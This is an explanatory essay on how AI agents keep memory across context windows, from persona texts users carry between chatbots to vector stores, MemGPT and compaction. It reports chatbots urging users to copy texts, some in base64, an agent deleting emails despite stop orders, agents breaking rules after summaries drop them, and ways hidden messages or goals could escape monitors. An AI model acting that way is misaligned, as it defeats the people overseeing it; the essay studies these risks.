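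Lopez gathered the cases without AI assistance, by reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. The cases show that people carried personas between chats and between companies, but they can't show how common this was, because people who never posted about their chatbot are missing. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that in about 30% of cases a persona led to a larger project, such as spreading seeds. This figure is also a share of the cases found, not of all chatbot users.

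Lopez found few full transcripts, so public posts often don't show whether a chatbot proposed a move to another model unprompted or after weeks of hints from the user. The timing is also hard to interpret. OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to past chats from 10 April 2025, and users credited that change with helping their personas persist. But the number of cases had already jumped at the start of the month, and Lopez thinks an update on 27 March is the likelier main cause. ChatGPT's memory may explain some of the continuity within ChatGPT, but not how a persona reached another company's model, which had no access to that memory.

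A reader of the post objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that people spread these texts by choice. If they believe a sentient being needs help, the reader said, posting its messages looks like misguided altruism, whereas a host doesn't usually volunteer for its parasite. Lopez replied that willingness makes no difference, since an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling. Lopez thinks the pattern most likely emerged mostly without anyone intending it.

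If thousands of chatbots produce thousands of texts, the ones that persuade readers to copy them will become more common, even if no model chose its words for that purpose. Another commenter similarly argued that claims of sentience help a text spread whether or not they are true. An episodic objective removes a model's incentive to plan beyond the answer, but users can still select, over many answers, the texts that are best at getting carried into the next chat.

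Withdrawing a model doesn't delete the texts either. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and brought it back a few days later after users campaigned for it. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline that month but expects the personas to survive through seeds, spores and openly available models. Many users also published long manifestos, hoping AI companies would train future models on them and so move some of the material from the context window into the weights.

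### Moving a profile to another company

AI companies now offer official tools for carrying a user's history from one assistant to another. Anthropic made Claude's memory available to Max subscribers on 23 October 2025 and to Pro subscribers over the following two weeks. TechRadar's *Claude AI is catching up fast with Memory for Pro users* reported at the time that users could already import and export it. Free users gained access on 2 March 2026, and MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) described the import tool as a way for newcomers to avoid starting from scratch.

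Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to move memories between assistants. The user pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into the old assistant to ask for everything it has stored or learned about them, including instructions, personal details, projects and corrections, in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key points and saves them as separate entries. To move memories out of Claude, the user asks it to write them out word for word and copies the text elsewhere.

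Google announced a similar tool for Gemini on 26 March 2026. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) explains that users can also upload a ZIP file of their full chat history and continue old conversations in Gemini. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that a ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive. Gemini accepts five files a day of up to 5 gigabytes each, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Google doesn't offer the import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models, so a conversation with one company's assistant can influence the weights of another company's model.

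A profile written by the old assistant may omit or invent details. Anthropic's prompt asks the assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but the assistant generates that confirmation too, so it may also be wrong. The new assistant then selects which details to keep. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. An archive keeps the original wording but can be far too long for a model to read in one call. Five gigabytes of plain English text would come to more than a billion tokens, so software has to pick out the relevant parts.

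The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that companies may trap users by holding on to their data, as earlier online services did. The organisation has drawn up a common format for exported AI conversations. It also points to a new tool, context-use, that turns a person's ChatGPT and Instagram archives into background information for agents such as OpenClaw, which act on the user's behalf as well as answering questions.

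### The person who carries the text

In all of these cases except Bing's, a person chose the text and gave it back to the model, or asked a company to do so. Even with Bing, people had to publish the conversations. A commenter on a post about long-term memory on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, raised the general possibility that humans could serve as a memory bank between prompts.

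A provider can't stop users from carrying conversations between chats by storing nothing itself. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) notes that the YPS AI Agent, a chatbot for young peacebuilders, stores nothing beyond the active session. That protects users whose phones or accounts might be searched, but they can still save a conversation and paste it into the next session. The provider could try to block pasted conversations, but that would also block people who want help with an interview transcript or a draft of a play.

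A person is arguably a better safeguard than an automatic script, because people can decline to carry a text, edit it first or forget about it. Even some of the people in Lopez's cases stopped, most often after the chatbot told them too blatant a lie. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, has built a tool called Selective Memory that searches an exported archive for keywords and patterns that suggest sensitive subjects, such as health or money. Users can then remove conversations or black out passages before moving the rest. Copying by hand is also slow, which limits how much text people can move.

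This reply is strongest when the person reads the text and can judge it independently. In one of Lopez's cases, two chatbots exchanging messages through their users switched to base64, which encodes text as gibberish-looking strings of letters and digits. The users apparently kept passing messages without knowing their contents. Other users could read every word but had come to trust the chatbot that asked them to copy the text. One Reddit user quoted by CivAI joked that people were being used as "copy and paste bots".

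Users' refusal to carry a text is an even weaker safeguard when a product has many users. If only one user in ten thousand is willing to carry a particular text, a product with a hundred million users still has ten thousand carriers, and any one of them can publish it for everyone else. Those who refuse protect their own chats, but the text stays in circulation. A carrier can also write a short program to do the copying, after which nobody needs to read the text.

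## Vector stores: Generative Agents and Auto-GPT

By 2023, developers were writing programs that did this copying automatically, for thousands of notes at a time. A program that saves everything soon has far more text than a context window can hold, so it has to select what to send with each call. AI Dungeon selected entries by keyword, so it could miss the one on Marta when the story called her "the innkeeper". The new programs searched by meaning, using a database called a vector store. It keeps each piece of text with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about.

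### Searching by meaning

An embedding comes from a neural network that developers have trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Nobody decides what the individual numbers stand for. If one reads a list as an arrow, what matters is its direction, and programs usually compare two arrows a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

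The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question "What should I cook tonight?" has the embedding (4, 3), the note "Ana is allergic to nuts" has (3, 4), and the note "The train leaves at six" has (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The similarity between the question and the allergy note is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and between the question and the train note it is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. The program therefore sends the allergy note, although it shares no words with the question.

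The model reads the text of that note, not the numbers. Similarity doesn't measure whether a note is still true. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting has moved to Thursday" are about the same thing, so a search can easily return the outdated one.

### A character's memory

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings to run the inhabitants of Smallville, a small town in a computer game resembling The Sims. A scaffold around OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo controlled each of the 25 characters. For each character, the scaffold kept a "memory stream", a growing list of sentences stored with the times they were added and last retrieved. The first entries came from a one-paragraph biography that the researchers wrote. The scaffold then added whatever the character did or saw, including details such as "The refrigerator is empty".

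"Generative Agents" reports that summarising the whole list worked badly. When asked what she was passionate about, a café worker called Isabella gave a bland answer about events and cleanliness. When the program retrieved selected memories instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

To select memories, the program gives each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

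- Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the memory is created, in answer to a prompt that gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation.

The program rescales each component so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds up each memory's components and sends the model as many of the top-scoring memories as fit in its context window.

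Suppose a baker called Nora has only three memories, and a neighbour asks if she is free on Saturday evening:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora promised Tom a cake for his party on Saturday evening | 40 | 0.818 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.72 + 0.75 + 1.00 = 2.47 |
| Nora is wiping the counter | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |
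| Nora's boyfriend has left her | 200 | 0.367 | 9 | 0.74 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

If there is room for only one memory, the model reads about the cake and can answer that Nora is busy. But if coffee then spills on the counter, the relevance scores might change to 0.70 for the promise, 0.86 for the wiping and 0.70 for the break-up. The promise's total score drops to 1.47 and the wiping's rises to 2.00, so the model reads about the counter instead. The promise is still in the store, but it doesn't affect what Nora does next.

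Recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval, so memories that are retrieved often keep high recency scores. Without retrieval, the score takes almost six days to halve. Over the two-day simulation it would have dropped only to 0.79, but the rescaling stretches even small differences to the full range from 0 to 1.

### Reflections and plans

Agents don't draw very good conclusions from observations alone. When the researchers asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often met but only in passing. The program therefore also writes "reflections". Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, it shows the model the 100 latest memories and asks for the three most important questions those memories could answer. It retrieves memories for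 each question, asks the model for insights that cite their evidence, and saves them in the same list. With reflections, Klaus picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so the store gradually fills with the model's own interpretations. The citations let a reader trace each conclusion to the events behind it, but a mistaken conclusion can still be retrieved later as evidence for another.

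Plans keep a character's actions consistent over a day. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, because lunch seemed reasonable each time. The program asks the model for a day's plan in five to eight parts, based on the character's description and a summary of the previous day. It breaks the plan into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and saves it in the memory stream. If something unexpected happens, the model can rewrite the rest of the plan.

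AI Dungeon's players had written their own notes, but in Smallville the model rated the memories, interpreted them and used them to plan, and no person had to approve what it wrote.

### A party two days away

The researchers started the simulation with Isabella intending to hold a Valentine's Day party and another character, Sam, intending to run for mayor. Nobody else knew of either plan. After two game days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party and eight knew that Sam was running. The researchers checked the characters' answers against their memory streams and confirmed that each had heard the news in a conversation. The share of pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222.

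Isabella invited guests, collected materials and got a friend to help decorate the café. Of the twelve characters who had heard about the party from others, five came. Three of the seven absentees said they had other commitments. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go that day, even though their invitations were in the store.

The search sometimes found one relevant memory and missed another. Tom, for example, remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party. Isabella's interests also changed. Other characters kept suggesting ideas for the party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. Later she said she was very interested in literature. Nobody had changed her original description, but the conversations had added to it. Park and colleagues warn that someone could use a conversation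 to plant a memory of an event that never happened.

To find out which parts of the memory mattered, they interviewed the characters at the end with some parts switched off. They also had crowdworkers watch a replay of each character's life and write answers in the character's voice. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers turned the rankings into ratings similar to those of chess players:

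| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory stream | 21.21 |

Every part of the memory improved the answers. The difference between the crowdworkers and the version without memory was not statistically significant, and the crowdworkers were not meant to represent the best that people can do.

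These ratings are weaker evidence about long-term goals than the party is. All the versions answered questions about the same two days, which the characters had spent with their full memory. Nobody ran the town again without plans or reflections to see whether the party would still take place. The researchers expected the gap between versions to be larger in such a test, but decided against one because the simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. Even the single run cost thousands of dollars and took several days.

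### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. It was meant to do real work on a user's computer. It quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. One user had it research headphones and write a summary of the best ones.

The program then ran a loop:

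1. It assembled an input from its standing instructions, the user's goals, some retrieved memories and as many recent messages as would fit, and asked the model to choose the next command.
2. The model replied with a command, such as searching Google, reading a web page or starting another agent.
3. The program carried out the command, after asking the user for permission unless "continuous mode" was on.
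4. It saved the model's reply, the result and any comment from the user, and started again.

At first, Auto-GPT included its whole list of saved memories in every call. *Pinecone Vectorized Memory*, an early change to the code, replaced the list with a database from the company Pinecone. Before each call, the program computed an embedding of 1,536 numbers for the last five messages and fetched the ten most similar memories. If these and the instructions came to more than 2,500 tokens, it dropped the least similar memories first. Unlike the Smallville agents, it did not consider a memory's age or importance.

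The same change removed the commands that let the model delete or overwrite a memory, so a mistaken note stayed in the store for the rest of the run. The program emptied the store at every start. Auto-GPT's vector store therefore let a run continue beyond the context window but kept no memory between runs, and anything the next run needed had to be in a file. According to *Memory*, a later page of the project's documentation, users who chose the Redis database could turn off the wiping, but most other stores were still wiped at each start.

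Runs often got stuck. The agent repeated the same subtask, switched to something else or built on information it had made up. Some developers blamed poor memory, since the agent didn't seem to know what it had already done. That explanation fits the design, which included the goals in every input but retrieved the record of progress by similarity. After a failed search, the most similar memories are likely to be earlier failed searches. Ten of them can crowd out a useful result from another part of the task, and a model that reads the same command ten times may well produce it again.

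Getting stuck in a loop was also expensive. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 of output. A run of 50 steps, with 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per step, would have cost $7.50 even if it made no progress.

### Why the databases went

The project removed the databases a few months after launch. In its bulletin for version 0.4.0, Auto-GPT announced that work on the memory system had made Pinecone and two similar databases incompatible. It also removed Redis, which it planned to bring back, and invited users to discuss whether the others should return. The default memory store was now a file on the user's computer. The list of changes in AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT v0.4.6* includes more warnings about "memory being disabled", which suggests that the agent had no working long-term memory for a while.

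The project gave a practical reason and didn't say that searching by meaning had failed. But a run had little need for a specialised database, because a thousand steps produce only about a thousand memories. Comparing a query with all of them takes roughly 1.5 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Dedicated databases are worth using for collections of millions of texts.

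Memory was also not the developers' main concern. In *AutoGPT Roadmap*, Pwuts ranks good decision-making first, reasoning that an engineer with a rock and some rope is more likely to build a raft than a monkey in a workshop. Gathering and recalling information ranks third. By 2026 the project had become a commercial platform, and AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026) describes an assistant that schedules agents to run when a user asks in a chat.

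### Retrieval in 2026

Searching by meaning is still common, but it is now one of several methods. Bergum wrote in December 2024 that vector databases are really search engines with vector features. Makers of vector databases were adding keyword search, while established search engines were adding embeddings.

Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, compared ten ways of giving an agent a long memory. In one test, each system processed five histories of about 360,000 tokens and then answered 60 questions about each. The same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers every time. Some of the results were:

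| System | What it does with new text | Correct answers | Energy used (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Indexes the words | 47.0% | 582 |
| embedRAG | Stores passages with their embeddings | 39.8% | 495 |
| GraphRAG | Has a model extract people, things and the links between them | 46.0% | 2,082 |
| Mem0 | Has a model extract facts and update or delete old ones | 32.0% | 4,878 |
| A-Mem | Has a model write notes, link them and revise older notes | 42.7% | 14,864 |

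BM25 is a decades-old formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It beat embedRAG, the system most like Auto-GPT's, and the systems in which a model organises the memories. It also had the highest average score, 55.8%, on a wider set of tests. Omri and colleagues caution that many of these tests reward exact matches. Keyword search struggles with paraphrases and questions that require combining several facts, and BM25's lead shrinks or disappears on the harder kinds of task. The models that extracted the memories were also small by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones might lose less.

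Reducing work at one stage often adds work at another. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Mem0 took hours to turn the histories into short facts, but then needed less than a tenth of a second per question, compared with about 38 seconds when resending the full history. In some newer systems, the model controls when to search and what to save. Many coding agents also keep plain text files that they can open by name, without embeddings.

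None of the ten systems deletes anything by default. A history of a million tokens takes up about 7 to 62 megabytes, so storage costs give operators little reason to delete it. The designers of oracles wanted forgetting to be automatic, but in these systems someone has to add it. Retrieving more text can also change how safely an agent behaves, and researchers have since begun to measure this effect.

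### Goals that people can read

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini see this kind of memory as a safety advantage. In an essay for a 2023 competition, they argue that "language agents" make a catastrophe from loss of control much less likely. Their main example is Smallville's characters, and Auto-GPT is another. A language agent calls a language model repeatedly and stores its beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences, so people can use these to explain and predict its behaviour as they would a person's.

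They think this helps with three problems. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In an earlier experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to turn the red block over. Developers can tell a language agent to put the red block on the blue one. Second, a system may learn a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. A system trained to open chests with keys, in a world where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys after it had more than enough. A language agent whose written goal is to open chests would have no reason to collect extra keys. Third, people can't read a plan in the weights of a neural network. A language agent's plan is in a file, so people could read it and stop an agent that planned to seize power. A less capable AI could do the reading for them.

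To show what this might be worth, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence. It multiplies the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then meet inputs that make them seek power, that they end up permanently disempowering humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe:

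0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

If language agents reduce the first and third probabilities to a tenth and the second to a half, the result is

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%.

With smaller reductions, of a half and a quarter, it is about 1.9%. The two results differ by a factor of almost 40, and the essay has no measurements to show which reductions are right. The difference shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption that the text reveals what the agent will do.

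Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that it may be safer not to build agents at all. But they suggest that if people do build them, the safest way may be to give a model like GPT-4 a longer memory and better tools, rather than make the model itself much more intelligent. This is nearly the opposite of resetting an oracle after every answer. Developers have since improved memory, tools and the models themselves.

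### What the text leaves out

A language model learns tendencies in training that aren't recorded in an agent's files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed its own goals. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. In reply, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know which answers would further its goals. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so to pursue a long plan it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

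The first part of this reply was already untrue of Auto-GPT, whose standing instructions told the model which commands it could use, that its short-term memory was limited, and that it should save important information to files. Developers now also train models specifically to work as agents. The reply could still hold for an agent whose designers hide its structure from the model, but a model that doesn't know what its tools do can't use them well.

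The second part is stronger, because a complicated plan needs a record, although a simple preference does not. Suppose a company's agent has the written goal of finding the cheapest suitable supplier, but training has left the model with a slight preference for one firm. Every comparison can then favor that firm, and the file would contain a series of reasonable-sounding purchases. The argument about rewards has the same problem. A written goal replaces the reward for a particular task, but developers still used rewards to train the model that interprets the goal.

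The stored reasons may also differ from the real ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave wrong answers that the user had hinted at, and justified them without mentioning the hint. They are not very worried, because a language agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and because GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar prompts. But an agent that reads web pages and messages will encounter many hints. In Smallville, suggestions from other characters changed Isabella's interests.

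In principle, a text can also contain a message that its readers don't notice. A note with 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, such as "begin" or "start", can carry any of about a million hidden messages. Copies of the same model might share a code without agreeing on one, since they have the same weights. But in Lopez's experiment with emojis, several models translated the same symbols very differently, which is a reason to doubt that such codes arise easily. Some stored text doesn't even look readable, such as the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI returns to its customers' programs.

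Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose further checks. A trusted older model could grade each plan for danger, and researchers could look for beliefs inside the neural network that the agent runs on. Both checks answer these objections better than the readable memory does, because neither relies entirely on the agent's own account.

Readable goals also help only if someone reads them and wants to intervene. In 2023, a user set up an Auto-GPT agent called ChaosGPT and openly gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The goal was clear, but the person in charge of the agent had written it. The agent reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets about people.

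A large vector store takes a long time to read. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even someone who read all of it would not know which ten memories the model had received before a particular decision, because that depended on embeddings, which people can't read. Operators can find out only if they save the complete input of every call along with the memories.

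## Summaries: MemGPT, compaction and what gets lost

A vector store keeps old text unchanged and sends the model a few pieces of it. When the context window is full, a scaffold can instead have the model summarise the work so far, then replace the original text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Most coding agents use it, and it can happen twenty times or more during a long task. If a summary leaves something out, the agent can recover it only from another source, such as a file.

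### A model that edits its own memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, sets out an early design in detail. GPT-4 then had a context window of 8,192 tokens, enough for about 140 short messages. MemGPT borrows a solution from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs can use more memory than the machine has. The context window takes the place of the fast memory.

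What the model reads is the "main context", which has three parts:

- fixed instructions that explain the memory system;
- a "working context", a small block of notes about the user and the agent's own role;
- a queue of recent messages, with a summary of the older ones at the front.

The "external context" consists of two databases. One keeps every message, and the other holds any other text, such as long documents.

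The model manages all this through function calls, which work like Auto-GPT's commands. For example, one function searches the old messages and another changes the working context. The scaffold adds the result, including any error message, to the main context. The model can also request another run immediately, so it can search several times before answering the user.

With the settings that Packer and colleagues give as examples, a GPT-4 agent running out of space would go through these steps:

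1. At 70% of the window, or about 5,700 tokens, the scaffold inserts a warning. The model can now save important details to the working context or a database.
2. At 100%, the scaffold removes enough messages to free half the window, about 4,100 tokens.
3. The model writes a new summary, based on the old summary and the removed messages.

The summary is recursive, with each version built on the one before, so a detail from the first hour stays only if it survives every later rewrite. The original message is still in the database, but the model has to initiate a search to find it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this problem "memory blindness". An agent has no particular reason to search for a nut allergy that its summary no longer mentions. Auto-GPT's program, by contrast, searched its store before every call to the model.

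The main test used conversations between people who had each played a consistent character over five chats. A language model wrote questions that could be answered only from those chats, and another judged the agents' answers. MemGPT could search the full history, while the same models without it got only a summary:

| Model | Correct with a summary | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
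| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The five chats had about a dozen messages each. At the paper's estimate of 50 tokens a message, they come to roughly 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted into GPT-4's window. The test therefore shows how much a summary can lose and that a model can find the missing details by searching, but not that searching works better than reading the whole history.

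Letta, one of the ten memory systems that Omri and colleagues compared, still uses MemGPT's design. The researchers had to limit how often smaller models could call Letta's memory functions, because some would otherwise make hundreds of duplicate calls.

### Compaction in coding agents

Coding agents made a simpler version standard. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. The scaffold prompts the model to summarize its progress, usually once the context window is 90–95% full. The model then continues in a new context that contains the standing instructions and the summary. Some scaffolds also keep the latest messages or the files in use word for word.

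A milder method deletes only the output of old commands. The model can still see that it opened a certain file, and can open it again if it needs the contents. Anthropic offers this through its API and reports that it improved results by 29% on an internal search test.

Some developers now train models to work across compactions. Cursor has its Composer model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The reward for finishing a task therefore also reinforces the summaries that helped finish it. Unlike Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, a model trained this way can earn reward by writing for its successor, because both contexts belong to the same task. Its objective can still be episodic, with an episode longer than one context window.

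Compaction does little harm to an agent's ability to finish a job. Salle and colleagues tested agents on three demanding kinds of task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They triggered compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it came at 160,000.

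None of the other methods tested clearly beat an ordinary summary, not even saving the entire old context in a file the agent could open. A coding agent seldom needs such a copy, since it can open the half-finished program and run the tests. But the scores don't measure whether the agent followed its rules.

### A false goal in a Pokémon game

Summaries can also preserve mistakes. In 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the model (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), describes how the scaffold replaced the record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. The model also kept a list of three main goals and several smaller ones. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and looked for errors.

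In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini decided several times that it needed the tea and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over. This mistake came from the weights, since the model had learned about both versions in training, but stored goals can keep such a mistake going. Comanici and colleagues say that the goal list and the second instance both contributed to fixations of this kind.

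They call an especially bad form of the problem "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. It could take a very long time to undo, and the model would pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. One was to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move.

A false goal can last because the model reads it at every turn, acts on it and describes those actions in the next summary. After 1,000 turns, ten summaries may mention the goal, while the observation that could have corrected it has been lost. Failing to reach the goal doesn't necessarily correct it, because a player who can't find an item may conclude that it is hidden somewhere else.

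The second instance was unlikely to notice the problem because it read the same context, including the false statements. Drexler argues that critics should differ from the system they check, and here that applies to what they read as well as how they work. A critic with only the current screen and a reliable guide to the game would not have inherited the mistake.

In a second run, the model had instructions to play as a complete newcomer and ignore anything it knew about the game. It avoided several errors from other versions but may have lost some useful knowledge. Such an instruction counters false memories from training, but it would not correct a false statement that the model had written into its own summary.

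### The deleted emails

A more damaging failure happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who had given an OpenClaw agent access to her email. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes in full, she had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost that instruction as a result.

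Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

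The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. It fits the events, but the screenshots show the agent's commands, not the summary it was working from. Yue had some doubt because she had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files before the incident and thought she might have missed one. The loss of the first instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. Perhaps those messages didn't reach the model during a run, which would be a separate fault in the scaffold.

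The story soon reached the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair in Barcelona. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford used the story to call for audits that trace what an agent did and who was responsible. In a case like Yue's, such an audit would need the text of every summary as well as the list of commands.

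In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a full inbox, asked for suggestions and told it not to act until it had permission. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a short message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

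The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Some deletions probably continued because summaries can change the task as well as drop the instruction. In one session, the summary turned the request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

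### Twenty summaries

Even a small risk of losing an instruction adds up. Suppose that a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, and that no one repeats it. Its chance of surviving two summaries is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For twenty it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. Twenty is a realistic number: when Salle and colleagues set compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models went through it 15 to 28 times per run on average.

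Now suppose that a summary is just as likely to omit the agent's goal, but that nine times out of ten the agent recovers a missing goal before it writes the next one, perhaps from a task file or the unfinished work. If p is the chance that the goal is in the latest summary, it settles where

p = 0.95 × (p + 0.9 × (1 − p)),

which gives p ≈ 0.94. After twenty summaries, or two hundred, the goal is still there about 94% of the time. By then the rule has almost certainly gone, although a single summary treats the two alike.

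Real losses are less regular. In the programming test used by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. If every rule had kept its first-round survival chance of about 69%, almost none would have been left by the tenth summary, but about a third remained.

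This is partly because models differ greatly. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. The averages for late summaries may also exaggerate how much is lost in an individual run, because they come only from runs with many compactions.

The missing rules didn't explain why agents broke them in this test, since Salle and colleagues found that cheating started before the first compaction. They suggest that cheating may instead lead to the omission, because an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to write down the rule against it.

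### Why goals outlast limits

In practice, too, summaries lose rules more often than goals. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, found 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and checked which were in the next summary. Overall, 19% were missing. The summaries omitted 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone.

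They suspect that a model summarises with the next step in mind. It can't continue without knowing what to build, but it can continue, incorrectly, without knowing a rule. The agent also keeps seeing signs of its goal in file names, failing tests and lists of remaining tasks. Following a prohibition usually leaves no such trace, so a folder that the agent must not touch looks the same as one it hasn't got to yet.

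Repetition also seems to help rules survive summarisation. Wang and colleagues looked at 126 constraints that programmers had written into descriptions of software problems. The best summariser kept only 28.6% of them, but most summarisers kept a larger share of these than of the constraints the researchers had inserted into other histories. In some of the sessions with programmer-written constraints, the agent had repeated the constraint while working.

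The same researchers got a worse result in their main test, where an average of 17% of inserted constraints survived. The test was hard because most of the summarisers were fairly small models and each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. The joined conversations can't be the whole explanation, because few constraints survived in long research tasks with a single user request either. A newer commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the kind of history and the wording of the request for a summary.

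Rules that a model has learned in training are much safer from compaction than rules that are only in its context. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), agents based on seven models read a rule, did some routine work, and then received a request that would break the rule. No agent broke it while it was still in the context, but 30% did after one compaction. Among agents that had never seen the rule, 47% broke it.

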